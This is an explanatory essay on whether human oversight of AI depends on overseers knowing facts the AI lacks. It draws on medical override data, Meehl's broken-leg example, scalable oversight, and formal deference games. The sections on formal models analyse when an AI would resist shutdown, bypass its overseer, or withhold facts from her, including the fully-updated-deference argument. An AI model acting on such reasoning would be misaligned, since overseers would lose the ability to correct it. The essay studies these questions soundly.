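# Does oversight depend on the overseer knowing things the AI does not?

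## Where a useful correction can come from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that someone can check, correct or veto what an AI system proposes. This overseer is usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model. An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, as when a doctor overrides software that checks prescriptions or a child welfare worker overrides a risk score. Overrides often turn out well because, as people tend to assume, the overseer knew something the AI did not, but good overrides can also have other causes. The cause matters because a fact that only the overseer has now may later be included in the AI's inputs.

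A doctor orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient with pneumonia. The hospital's ordering software halts the order with a warning because the patient's allergy list includes penicillin. The doctor overrides the warning because the patient took amoxicillin last winter without trouble, and the patient has no trouble this time either. Such cases are common. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists "patient tolerated before" among the usual reasons doctors record for dismissing allergy alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that about half the alerts at one Alabama hospital concerned a patient who had received the same drug since the allergy went on file.

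### Five sources of correction

Suppose the patient mentioned last winter's treatment in the consulting room and nobody wrote it down. The doctor then has private information, meaning relevant facts that one party has and the other lacks. Nothing is wrong with the software's reasoning. The warning would not appear if the software had the missing fact and a sensible rule for using it.

Whether information counts as private depends on what the AI receives, which may be much less than the institution has on file. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) discusses facts that influence an outcome but never reach the model. Some exist only in a person's memory, such as what a caller to a child abuse hotline said. Others are ordinary data that nobody connected to the model. For example, an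 algorithm that predicts recovery after cardiac arrest may use only brain-wave recordings, while the doctor also has a series of test results. Holstein and colleagues add that people often do not know which facts the AI is missing. A doctor who does not know this could easily count last winter's treatment twice, or leave it out because they assume the software accounted for it.

Suppose the software's inputs now include last winter's treatment, and the warning still appears. The doctor reads the same chart, notices that the "allergy" on the list was nausea, which is a side effect and not a sign of an immune reaction, and concludes that the risk is small. The doctor's advantage here is better judgment, meaning a more accurate conclusion from the same facts. A better program could remove that advantage without any new data.

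A doctor with neither kind of advantage can still correct the software if the two err on different patients. Both might make rough guesses from the same chart and be equally accurate over a year, but on this patient the software's guess was too high and the doctor's was about right. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 25 yes-or-no decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, but they both get only 5 of the same cases wrong, so the human, though less accurate overall, is right on 8 of the AI's 13 mistakes. The example is generous, because if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 cases and the human could correct about 5.

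Somebody can collect those gains only by choosing the right answer in each case without knowing in advance which it is. With numerical estimates, nobody has to choose, because the estimates can be averaged. An overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel, and if two unbiased estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has half the variance of either one.

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. The formal definition that Hemmer and colleagues use requires the team's average error to be strictly lower than that of its better member. Most teams in their survey of earlier experiments did better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. Complementarity is still hard to achieve with more recent models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working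 with an AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

The doctor and the software can disagree about the drug even when their predictions match. Both might put the chance of a rash at 2%, but the software's designers set it to warn of any possible reaction, while the doctor is weighing a rash against untreated pneumonia. The doctor then overrides the warning because of a different objective. Whether the override counts as a correction depends on whose objective should govern the decision, which more data about the patient would not settle.

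Finally, the doctor may start with no relevant fact and no better estimate, but with a way to find out. The doctor could give a small dose under observation, or look up the entry that triggered the warning and ask the patient about it. This source is easy to confuse with private information because the doctor has a new fact after checking, but at the start the doctor had only the ability to check.

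That ability matters most when the overseer could not have produced the answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people specialised exam questions, and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes they had. Participants could freely question a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some useful tactics, such as asking again and checking whether the answers were consistent, require little knowledge of the subject. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. It also did not separate the effect of testing the assistant's answers from the effect of participants' own knowledge and judgment.

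An overseer can have any of these advantages and fail to use it. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, it leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A doctor makes the first kind of error by following advice to withhold amoxicillin when the chart shows the patient was treated with it last winter, and the second by giving a dangerous drug because no warning appeared.

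People can have this bias and still benefit from an AI's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. A citation supporting the model's answer made them more likely to accept it, correct or not. They adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35% against 92%). Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the task alone.

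### Why a less accurate expert can still add something

To keep these sources apart, let Y be the outcome, X the facts that both parties have, U the overseer's private information, and H the human's decision. For the amoxicillin order, Y is whether the patient reacts, X is the allergy list and the order itself, U is last winter's treatment, and H is the choice to give or withhold the drug. This set-up follows *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which treats the outcome as an unknown function of X and U plus noise, and the expert's decision as another function of X and U plus its own noise, while an algorithm can use X but not U.

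If H still helps to predict Y after X is fully taken into account, the human contributes something that no algorithm working from X could supply. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test of this condition for records of past decisions. Better judgment about X does not meet the condition, because a good enough algorithm could have drawn the same conclusion.

It might seem simpler to ask who is more accurate, and to drop the human if the answer is the algorithm. Alur and colleagues use a small example to show what this would miss. Let

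Y = X + U + noise,

where X and U are independent and each averages zero. An algorithm that has only X does best to predict X. The expert has both facts but reasons crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

H = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise,

where the sign of a number is +1 or −1.

In a simple example without noise, X is +3 or −3 and U is +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely.

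| X | U | Outcome Y | Algorithm's prediction | Expert who uses U | Expert who ignores U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| −3 | +1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The algorithm misses by 1 every time. The expert who uses U misses by 2 every time and looks like a poor forecaster, but anyone who has both X and this expert's number can work out the exact outcome. When X is +3, the expert's number includes +1 on account of X. Subtracting that 1 leaves U, and adding U to 3 gives the outcome. The expert who ignores U misses by 3 half the time and by 1 the other half. Both experts therefore miss by 2 on average, but only the first supplies the information the algorithm lacks.

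There is no formula for removing a real overseer's crude habits from their predictions, so a designer would have to learn from past cases how to combine those predictions with the AI's. Alur and colleagues therefore treat extra information as necessary but not sufficient for complementarity. They found a real example of such information in emergency medicine, where doctors' admission decisions contained information missing from a risk score that was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

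### Meehl's broken leg

The question predates AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether trained experts or simple statistical formulas better predict what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the best-known example from Meehl's book. A table of past behaviour gives a Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday. If Glotz has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows this will lower the forecast to almost zero, but the table will still give 90%.

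The broken leg is a case of U. It is too rare to have a column in the table, but it decides the outcome when it occurs. The evidence Meehl collected went against trusting experts over formulas, although this example alone seems to support trusting them. In one early study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by giving them a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the formula's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men each predicted were unlikely to violate parole, the formula was correct for 86% and the psychiatrists for 85% and 80%. Among those predicted to be likely violators, the formula was correct for 51% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%.

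Later reviews found much the same. Across 136 comparisons that Grove and colleagues gathered in 2000, mechanical methods were clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 10% of the 48 comparisons favoured the clinicians.

Recht argues that this result is close to a matter of definition once one accepts Meehl's rules. The rules require a short list of possible outcomes, the same data for both sides, and scoring by the average over many cases. Put everyone with the same data x into one group, and let q be the share of that group for whom the outcome occurs. Since the data give no means of telling members of the group apart, all of them must get the same forecast p. Under a common scoring method, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the group's average penalty is

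q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best possible forecast is therefore a rate, which is what a statistical table estimates. An expert with the same data can equal it and cannot beat it. Actual formulas fall short of this ideal, and Recht lists the reasons: too few useful inputs, missing data, and above all populations that change faster than anyone updates the rule.

The argument depends on the same data leading to the same forecast, but a broken leg is a difference between two Fridays that look alike in the data. So the example and the statistics do not conflict. Formulas do well when they and the experts both work from X, but an expert who also knows U may be able to improve on the formula. The reviews cannot show that experts had nothing to add, because they compare accuracy, and the two imaginary experts in the table above had the same average miss.

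A clinician who says that a case is different may be wrong, though, and one who makes such exceptions too often will do worse than the actuarial table. Meehl therefore proposed counting how often such claims prove correct, so that "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht objects that scoring by averages is itself a choice. A doctor or a judge may care about benefits that the score leaves out, and the patient or defendant cares more about their own case than about the average. This is again the dispute over objectives, which counting correct predictions cannot resolve.

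### Scalable oversight and the movement of facts

Meehl's rules covered only data that a machine could read, which in the 1950s left a great deal to the clinician. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations link ChatGPT to authorised patient records. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes clinicians consulting charts from within the product. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that in October 2026 the records company Epic launched a feature that lets its AI agents get information and carry out tasks in other firms' applications.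 If someone recorded last winter's amoxicillin, or the patient mentioned it in a message that a connected application stores, that fact has moved from U to X, because a model can now have it too.

The same models are also becoming more capable. Scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research, addresses this by developing methods for a less capable overseer to supervise a more capable AI. The term's meaning has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. Such an overseer might judge any single answer well but lack the time to judge them all. Bowman and colleagues instead considered systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise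 describes supervising AI whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's.

Under the newer definition, an overseer can no longer count on having better judgment. Proposed methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, aim to make overseers better at testing answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. For now, then, oversight may depend heavily on what overseers know. If most of their useful corrections have come from private information, every new link between a model and a records system removes some of the reason to have overseers. If the corrections have come mainly from different objectives or from testing, these links could do little harm and might even help by giving overseers more to check an answer against.

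## Formal models of why a machine should defer

An overseer can correct an AI only if the AI defers, meaning that it hands over the decision or accepts correction. A machine with a goal has a reason to refuse. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so preventing that helps it carry out its orders, even if it has no instinct for survival.

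Since 2016, researchers have used small mathematical games to look for conditions under which a machine would defer to a human. In most of these games, the machine defers because the human knows something it does not, so the games also show what happens to deference once the machine learns that information.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The action is worth V to a human, where V may be positive or negative. The human knows V, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0, whoever does it.

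Acting at once is worth E[V], the average of V over the robot's beliefs. If that average is negative, the robot does better to switch itself off, so the best it can do without the human is max(E[V], 0). If it waits, a rational human permits the action when V is positive and stops it when V is negative. Waiting therefore brings V in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which averages E[max(V, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

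E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0).

This gain cannot be negative, because max(V, 0) is always at least as large as both V and 0. When E[V] is positive, the gain equals E[max(−V, 0)], the average harm that the human prevents.

Suppose the robot's belief about V is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(V, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. With σ = 1 this comes to 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698. Acting at once is worth 0.5, so deferring gains about 0.198. With σ = 0.25 the same sum gives 0.502 and the gain is only about 0.002. In the uncertain case the action has a 31% chance of being harmful, and does 0.64 of harm on average when it is. In the more confident case the chance is about 2% and the average harm 0.09, which leaves the human little to prevent.

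The gain disappears once the robot is certain of the sign of V, even if it doesn't know the amount. A robot that is sure an action is worth between 1 and 100, for example, has nothing to learn from asking whether to go ahead.

The human's choice matters to the robot only because it depends on V. If the human pressed the switch at random, a press would carry no information about V, and the expected payoff of waiting would be some fraction of E[V]. The robot could always do at least as well by deciding for itself. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues altered the machine's goal directly, which could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot with real doubts about V strictly prefers to leave the switch alone.

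The human may know V because she knows a fact about the world or because she knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focus mostly on what she wants. They assume that people cannot write down their preferences completely, which makes preferences a form of private information. They also note that a robot that knew her preferences perfectly could still lack a key fact and choose an action she knows would be disastrous.

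In the amoxicillin example, the doctor and the software had different objectives, and the software kept its own threshold for warnings whatever the doctor did. The robot in the game has no objective apart from the human's, so it would take the doctor's override as evidence of how the doctor weighs a rash against untreated pneumonia. This turns a disagreement about aims into missing information, which the robot can learn.

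In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how the gap between what a human and an AI know about her preferences can close. The human first sends the AI a list of comparisons, for example that she likes a risotto with 6.5 units of butter better than one with 3.5. The AI fits a curve to these comparisons, and after 30 of them its best estimate ranks the amounts of butter as she does. They then let the human make mistakes and find that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her preferences.

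Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to test whether designers could secure a robot's deference by making it very unsure of itself. The robot served its users best when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss to users grew when it had more actions to choose from.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

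People can make mistakes when they use an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is likely to choose badly.

The simplest way to include mistakes is to suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever V is. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work with a slightly more general version, in which she may err more often on harmful actions than on good ones. Let G be the average benefit from the good cases, E[max(V, 0)], and L the average harm from the bad ones, E[max(−V, 0)]. A robot that acts at once earns G − L. If it waits, the human lets through a share 1 − e of the benefit and a share e of the harm,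 which is worth (1 − e)G − eL. When acting at once is better than doing nothing, waiting therefore gains

L − e(G + L),

and is worthwhile only if e is below L/(G + L).

For the normal belief with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, G is 0.698 and L is 0.198, so the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 22% of the time. With standard deviation 0.25, the limit falls to about 0.4%. A robot certain that the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and it loses by deferring to one who sometimes does.

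A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people are more careful when a lot is at stake. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the human errs often when V is close to zero and rarely when it is large. They show that the gain from deferring is then

σ² × R − |μ| × C,

where R is the average rate at which the human's probability of permitting the action rises with V, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what her interventions would cost if they had nothing to do with V. The other term rewards her for responding to V, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

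Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg's group models a mistaken human as someone trying to get the worst outcome. They prefer to model a human who cannot tell two nearly equal options apart. Under either model, a robot defers less as it grows more certain or as it expects the human to make more mistakes.

The robot estimates both of those quantities itself. If it underestimates the harm it might do, or overestimates how often people are wrong, it will bypass an overseer whose help it needs. For example, a hospital that wanted its software to accept more overrides could not rely on the software's own estimate of how often doctors are mistaken.

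### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game has one round, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from MIRI, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

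The case for deference starts from these premises:

1. The AI wants to achieve the correct goal, which is one of three candidates, A, B or C, and it does not know which.
2. No single outcome does well by all three.
3. Humans know the correct goal, in the sense that what they do when left alone serves it fairly well.

Suppose the AI is pursuing A and sees its programmers walk towards the off switch. By the third premise, this is evidence against A, so the AI now gives B and C a 50% chance each. It could pursue a compromise worth, say, 4 points out of 10 whichever of the two is correct. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue the correct goal and get 6 points. The AI might be much better than the humans at achieving any given goal, but it does not know which one to pursue, so it should let them switch it off.

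Uncertainty about its goal gives an AI a reason to defer only if the candidate goals are hard to reconcile. Arbital gives the example of an AI that knows its correct goal is to make either paperclips or staples, but not which. It would fill half the universe with each, because under either goal that beats anything humans are likely to do.

The objection comes from two further premises:

4. The AI can learn the correct goal by watching people.
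5. It can foresee now that it will learn this.

The AI could then also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows whether B or C is correct, and pursue that goal itself. If this would bring 9 points, it beats the 6 from shutting down. An AI that expects to learn later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Arbital argues that the obvious repair, making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve, would undo the case for deference. If humans' actions serve the correct goal, those actions reveal it. If their actions revealed nothing because they served B and C about equally well, then no single goal would need humans' special knowledge, and the AI could probably find an even better compromise. Doubts that no observation could settle do not help either, because the AI would weight each goal by its probability and pursue the weighted sum, exactly as if its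 designers had given it one fixed goal.

Arbital argues that an AI that stops deferring once it seems to have learned the correct goal will probably have learned the wrong one. The AI starts with a range of possible goals and a rule for choosing between them on the evidence. If the range or the rule is faulty, even unlimited evidence will lead it to a goal its designers never intended. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an AI instructed to satisfy human preferences. It plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

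Supporters of the uncertainty approach reply that the worrying cases assume the AI initially gave the true human goal zero probability, which any sensible design would avoid. If the true goal is among the candidates, they argue, an AI that resists shutdown does so because it expects shutdown to leave humans worse off by their own standards. Humans should be glad it resists if it is right, and more capable systems should be wrong less often. On this view, the real difficulties are including the right goal among the candidates and keeping the AI's beliefs accurate when developers compete to build systems that get things done, rather than deference itself.

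The reply is weakest where it claims that greater capability will correct the mistake. What the AI counts as a mistake depends partly on its own rule for inferring goals. If that rule treats a person's bad habits as preferences, the AI will infer that someone who keeps skipping their medicine wants to skip it, and more observation will only make it more confident. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write a rule that would give the right answer even with unlimited data. They hoped for an AI that would accept correction so that they would not have to write one. Uncertainty about goals cannot remove that need, because the uncertainty ends once the AI has learned everything its rule allows.

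Before then, cognitive science might improve fast enough that the best rule available is always good enough for the systems in use. An AI might also learn that people want to be able to correct it, which is narrower than learning all of human values. That would be a preference like any other, and learning more about people would strengthen it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explores a related design, in which the human sends a shutdown command together with her preferences over actions. It requires that the AI neither block the shutdown mechanism nor trigger it. Such a command would help with a fully updated AI only if the AI obeyed it for some reason other than what the command reveals about her preferences.

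The two sides disagree more about whether anyone can get the rule right than about the mathematics. Both accept that the overseer's private information gives an AI reason to defer only until the AI learns it. After that, the AI would need correction only if its rule were wrong, and in that case it would resist.

### When the AI has facts of its own

In the original off-switch game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example a woman asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code available for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs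 for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks first, the human must decide from the version alone. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she permits it only with version 2.0. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

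They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then brings +3 or −1, and she still permits modern code only on version 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She is perfectly rational and the AI shares her aims, yet their best plan has the AI bypass her half the time. Under this plan, legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, which anyone who knew both facts would have prevented.

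If either the human or the AI could tell the other what they know, they would run the code only in the two good cases and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that whoever knows everything the other knows can decide alone, even if neither knows the whole truth. The AI therefore never needs to defer if the human can pass on everything she has seen. Giving a hospital's model a patient's full history would have this effect if the model shared the doctor's aims and reasoned as well as the doctor. Likewise, an AI that can pass on everything it has seen can always leave the decision to the human. Both arrangements do equally well in the formal model, so the ability to share information is not by itself a reason to put the AI in charge.

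Between these extremes, better information or communication can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the woman can see only the first digit of the version. Once she can see the full number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. She can now block the one disastrous combination without blocking others, but only if the AI asks her about the type of code that can cause it. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the AI one more message to send changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

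This is partly because a request for permission carries information. In the file example, if the woman knows the AI's plan, she can infer from the request that the code is modern. But similar reversals also occur when she ignores this clue. In that case, giving her better information can lower the payoff, so an AI that shares her aims could have a reason to keep facts from her.

These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. Their model has a single round, a rational human, a payoff that both sides share, and no penalty for using the human's attention. They also warn that the payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, so the plan that maximizes it may not be best for her.

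Attention does cost something, and Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, include that cost. At every step the AI either acts or asks, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to trust it or to oversee it. A correction happens only when the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. They prove that if the two share the same rewards, any switch from asking to acting that benefits the AI cannot hurt the human. This is close to true by definition, as they acknowledge, and it weakens quickly when rewards differ. If each side's reward can depart from a common one by up to κ per step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose as much as

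4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. For comparison, the penalty for a safety violation in their simulated grid world is 50.

In the grid world, the underlying policy learned its route before the designers added lava to the map, so it walks straight through the lava. The simulated human overseer recognises lava but does not know where the goal is, and corrects the AI by choosing a safe step at random. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, with the AI asking for help at about 28% of steps. An overseer much less skilled than the AI was enough because it could see a danger that was absent when the underlying policy was trained.

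*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides to this game. Only the human knows what she values, and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. This is worth +430 to the floor operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors can detect a broken bracket, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of one. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so based only on what she knows, she would let the robot go ahead.

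Now suppose the bracket is broken. The robot could ask for oversight, which lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator does not take the request as a sign of danger, she will rely on her average of +49 and approve. The robot gains nothing by asking, so it does not ask, and the load falls, even though the robot knew this would happen and neither party wanted it.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop it. The robot gives a 50% chance that she would mind the damage. Asking when it finds a hazard therefore saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average for a cost of 100, and would be worthwhile even if that chance were as low as 12%. The operator's estimate of the danger no longer matters to the decision, because she can infer from the request that the danger is real.

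Without such an understanding, she would have to believe before any request that the chance of a broken bracket was above 34%. She might come to believe this by watching loads fall, but then she would be learning from the accidents that oversight should prevent. Tong also considers a robot that accepts a penalty for asking even while she still ignores its requests, so that she learns what they mean for later rounds. The best long-run mixture of these approaches remains an open problem. In this game, the AI has the decisive fact, while the operator contributes her preferences and the power to stop. The quality of her oversight depends on whether she learns that fact.

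### What a veto is worth

In all these games the AI can choose not to consult anyone. Suppose instead that it must submit every action to an overseer whose veto it cannot evade. An action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The good cases add 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the average and the bad ones subtract 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

An AI that cannot tell good cases from bad does best to act every time, which yields a benefit of 1.4 and a harm of 0.6, for a net value of 0.8. An overseer who can tell them apart, but is wrong at a rate e, lets through a benefit of 1.4(1 − e) and a harm of 0.6e, for a net value of 1.4 − 2e. Adding the overseer is therefore an improvement if e is below 30%.

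If the AI knows the facts that distinguish the cases, shares the overseer's aims and uses the facts correctly, it proposes only good actions and achieves a payoff of 1.4 without oversight. The overseer then prevents no harm but still blocks a fraction e of the good actions, which reduces the payoff by 1.4e.

The overseer regains a purpose if the AI may have different aims. Suppose that with probability q it knows which actions are harmful and proposes them anyway. Alone it earns 1.4 − 0.6q. With the overseer the total is 1.4(1 − e) − 0.6qe. The overseer therefore helps only if

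e < 0.6q/(1.4 + 0.6q).

This is the limit L/(G + L) from the off-switch game, with the remaining harm, 0.6q, in place of L.

| The AI | Earns alone | With an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time | Overseer helps if wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the cases apart | 0.80 | 1.20 | 30% |
| Can tell, same aims | 1.40 | 1.26 | never helps |
| Can tell, q = 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.25 | about 4% |
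| Can tell, q = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.23 | about 18% |

Giving a well-intentioned AI the facts changes the overseer's contribution from +0.40 to −0.14, even though the overseer's skill stays the same. Because gains and losses are equally large here, the limit in the last column is the share of the AI's proposals that are harmful. If q were 1, the limit would return to 30%, so an AI that recognises harm but does not care about it needs as much oversight as one that cannot recognise it.

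The figures assume that reviewing uses no resources, that the overseer can only approve or block, and that the overseer is equally likely to be wrong about good and harmful actions. They also assume that the overseer judges each action without considering how reliable the AI's proposals usually are. An overseer who knew both their own error rate and the AI's would stop using the veto once it did more harm than good, after which oversight would neither block good actions nor prevent harmful ones.

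An AI with different aims might also choose harmful actions that look good. Suppose q is 0.5 and the overseer blocks 10% of good actions, a loss of 0.14. The harm at stake is 0.3, so the overseer must catch at least 47% of the harmful proposals to be worth having.

The case for keeping an overseer is stronger when a harmful action would cause a larger loss. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI's aims are wrong (q = 0.1), increasing that loss from 2 to 20 raises the limit on the overseer's error rate from about 4% to 30%. An overseer who makes mistakes fairly often and knows nothing the AI doesn't is then still worth keeping.

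## Testing records of expert decisions for knowledge the algorithm lacks

The formal models specify in advance what the human knows. Hospital and court records usually include the inputs an algorithm used (X), the expert's decision (H) and the outcome (Y), but not the expert's private information (U). Researchers can still test statistically for its effects. If two patients have identical inputs, and doctors regularly admit the one who turns out to need a hospital, the doctors must be responding to something outside X.

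### Swapping decisions between matched cases

ExpertTest, the test Alur and colleagues built for such records, assumes that H adds no information about Y beyond what X provides. If so, swapping the decisions for two patients with the same X should not, on average, change how well the decisions fit the outcomes. The analyst pairs cases with identical or nearly identical inputs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions. Repeating this produces many artificial records. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions do, the assumption is probably false.

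In the following made-up example, an error means admitting a patient who stays well or sending home one who comes to harm.

| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Real errors | Errors if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, came to harm | Sent home, stayed well | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admitted, came to harm | Sent home, stayed well | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admitted, came to harm | Sent home, stayed well | 0 | 2 |
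| 4 | Admitted, came to harm | Sent home, stayed well | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Admitted, came to harm | Admitted, stayed well | 1 | 1 |

Swapping makes no difference in pair 5, because both patients received the same decision. The other four pairs can come out in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways, and only the real one has as few as 1 error. ExpertTest settles ties by a coin toss, so the chance of doing this well by luck is half of 1/16, or about 3%. If the doctors had got pair 4 the wrong way round, the real total would be 3 errors. One of the 16 arrangements would then have fewer errors and four would have the same number. Counting half the ties gives (1 + 2)/16, or 19%, which would be weak evidence.

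A pair that is the wrong way round always contains one needless admission and one missed patient, so the result does not depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Being generally more cautious than the algorithm does not count as extra knowledge in this test.

### The bleeding study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. A doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. A standard algorithm for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. Scores run from 0 to 23, and under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

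About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome, meaning that they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

| Rule | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
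| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Whether the score is more accurate than the doctors depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, the score is right far more often, but using it would mean sending home more than a quarter of the patients who will have an adverse outcome. With a cutoff of 0, it is about as cautious as the doctors and slightly less accurate.

Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine facts. Swapping the two decisions would change the number of errors in only 44 of these pairs, and in 42 of those it would add errors. The real decisions had fewer errors than almost all of the 1,000 artificial records made by random swaps. In the first 100 pairs alone, swapping would add errors in five pairs and remove them in one. The chance of getting such a result by luck is 6.25% when counted by hand as before, and 6.1% when estimated from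 the random swaps.

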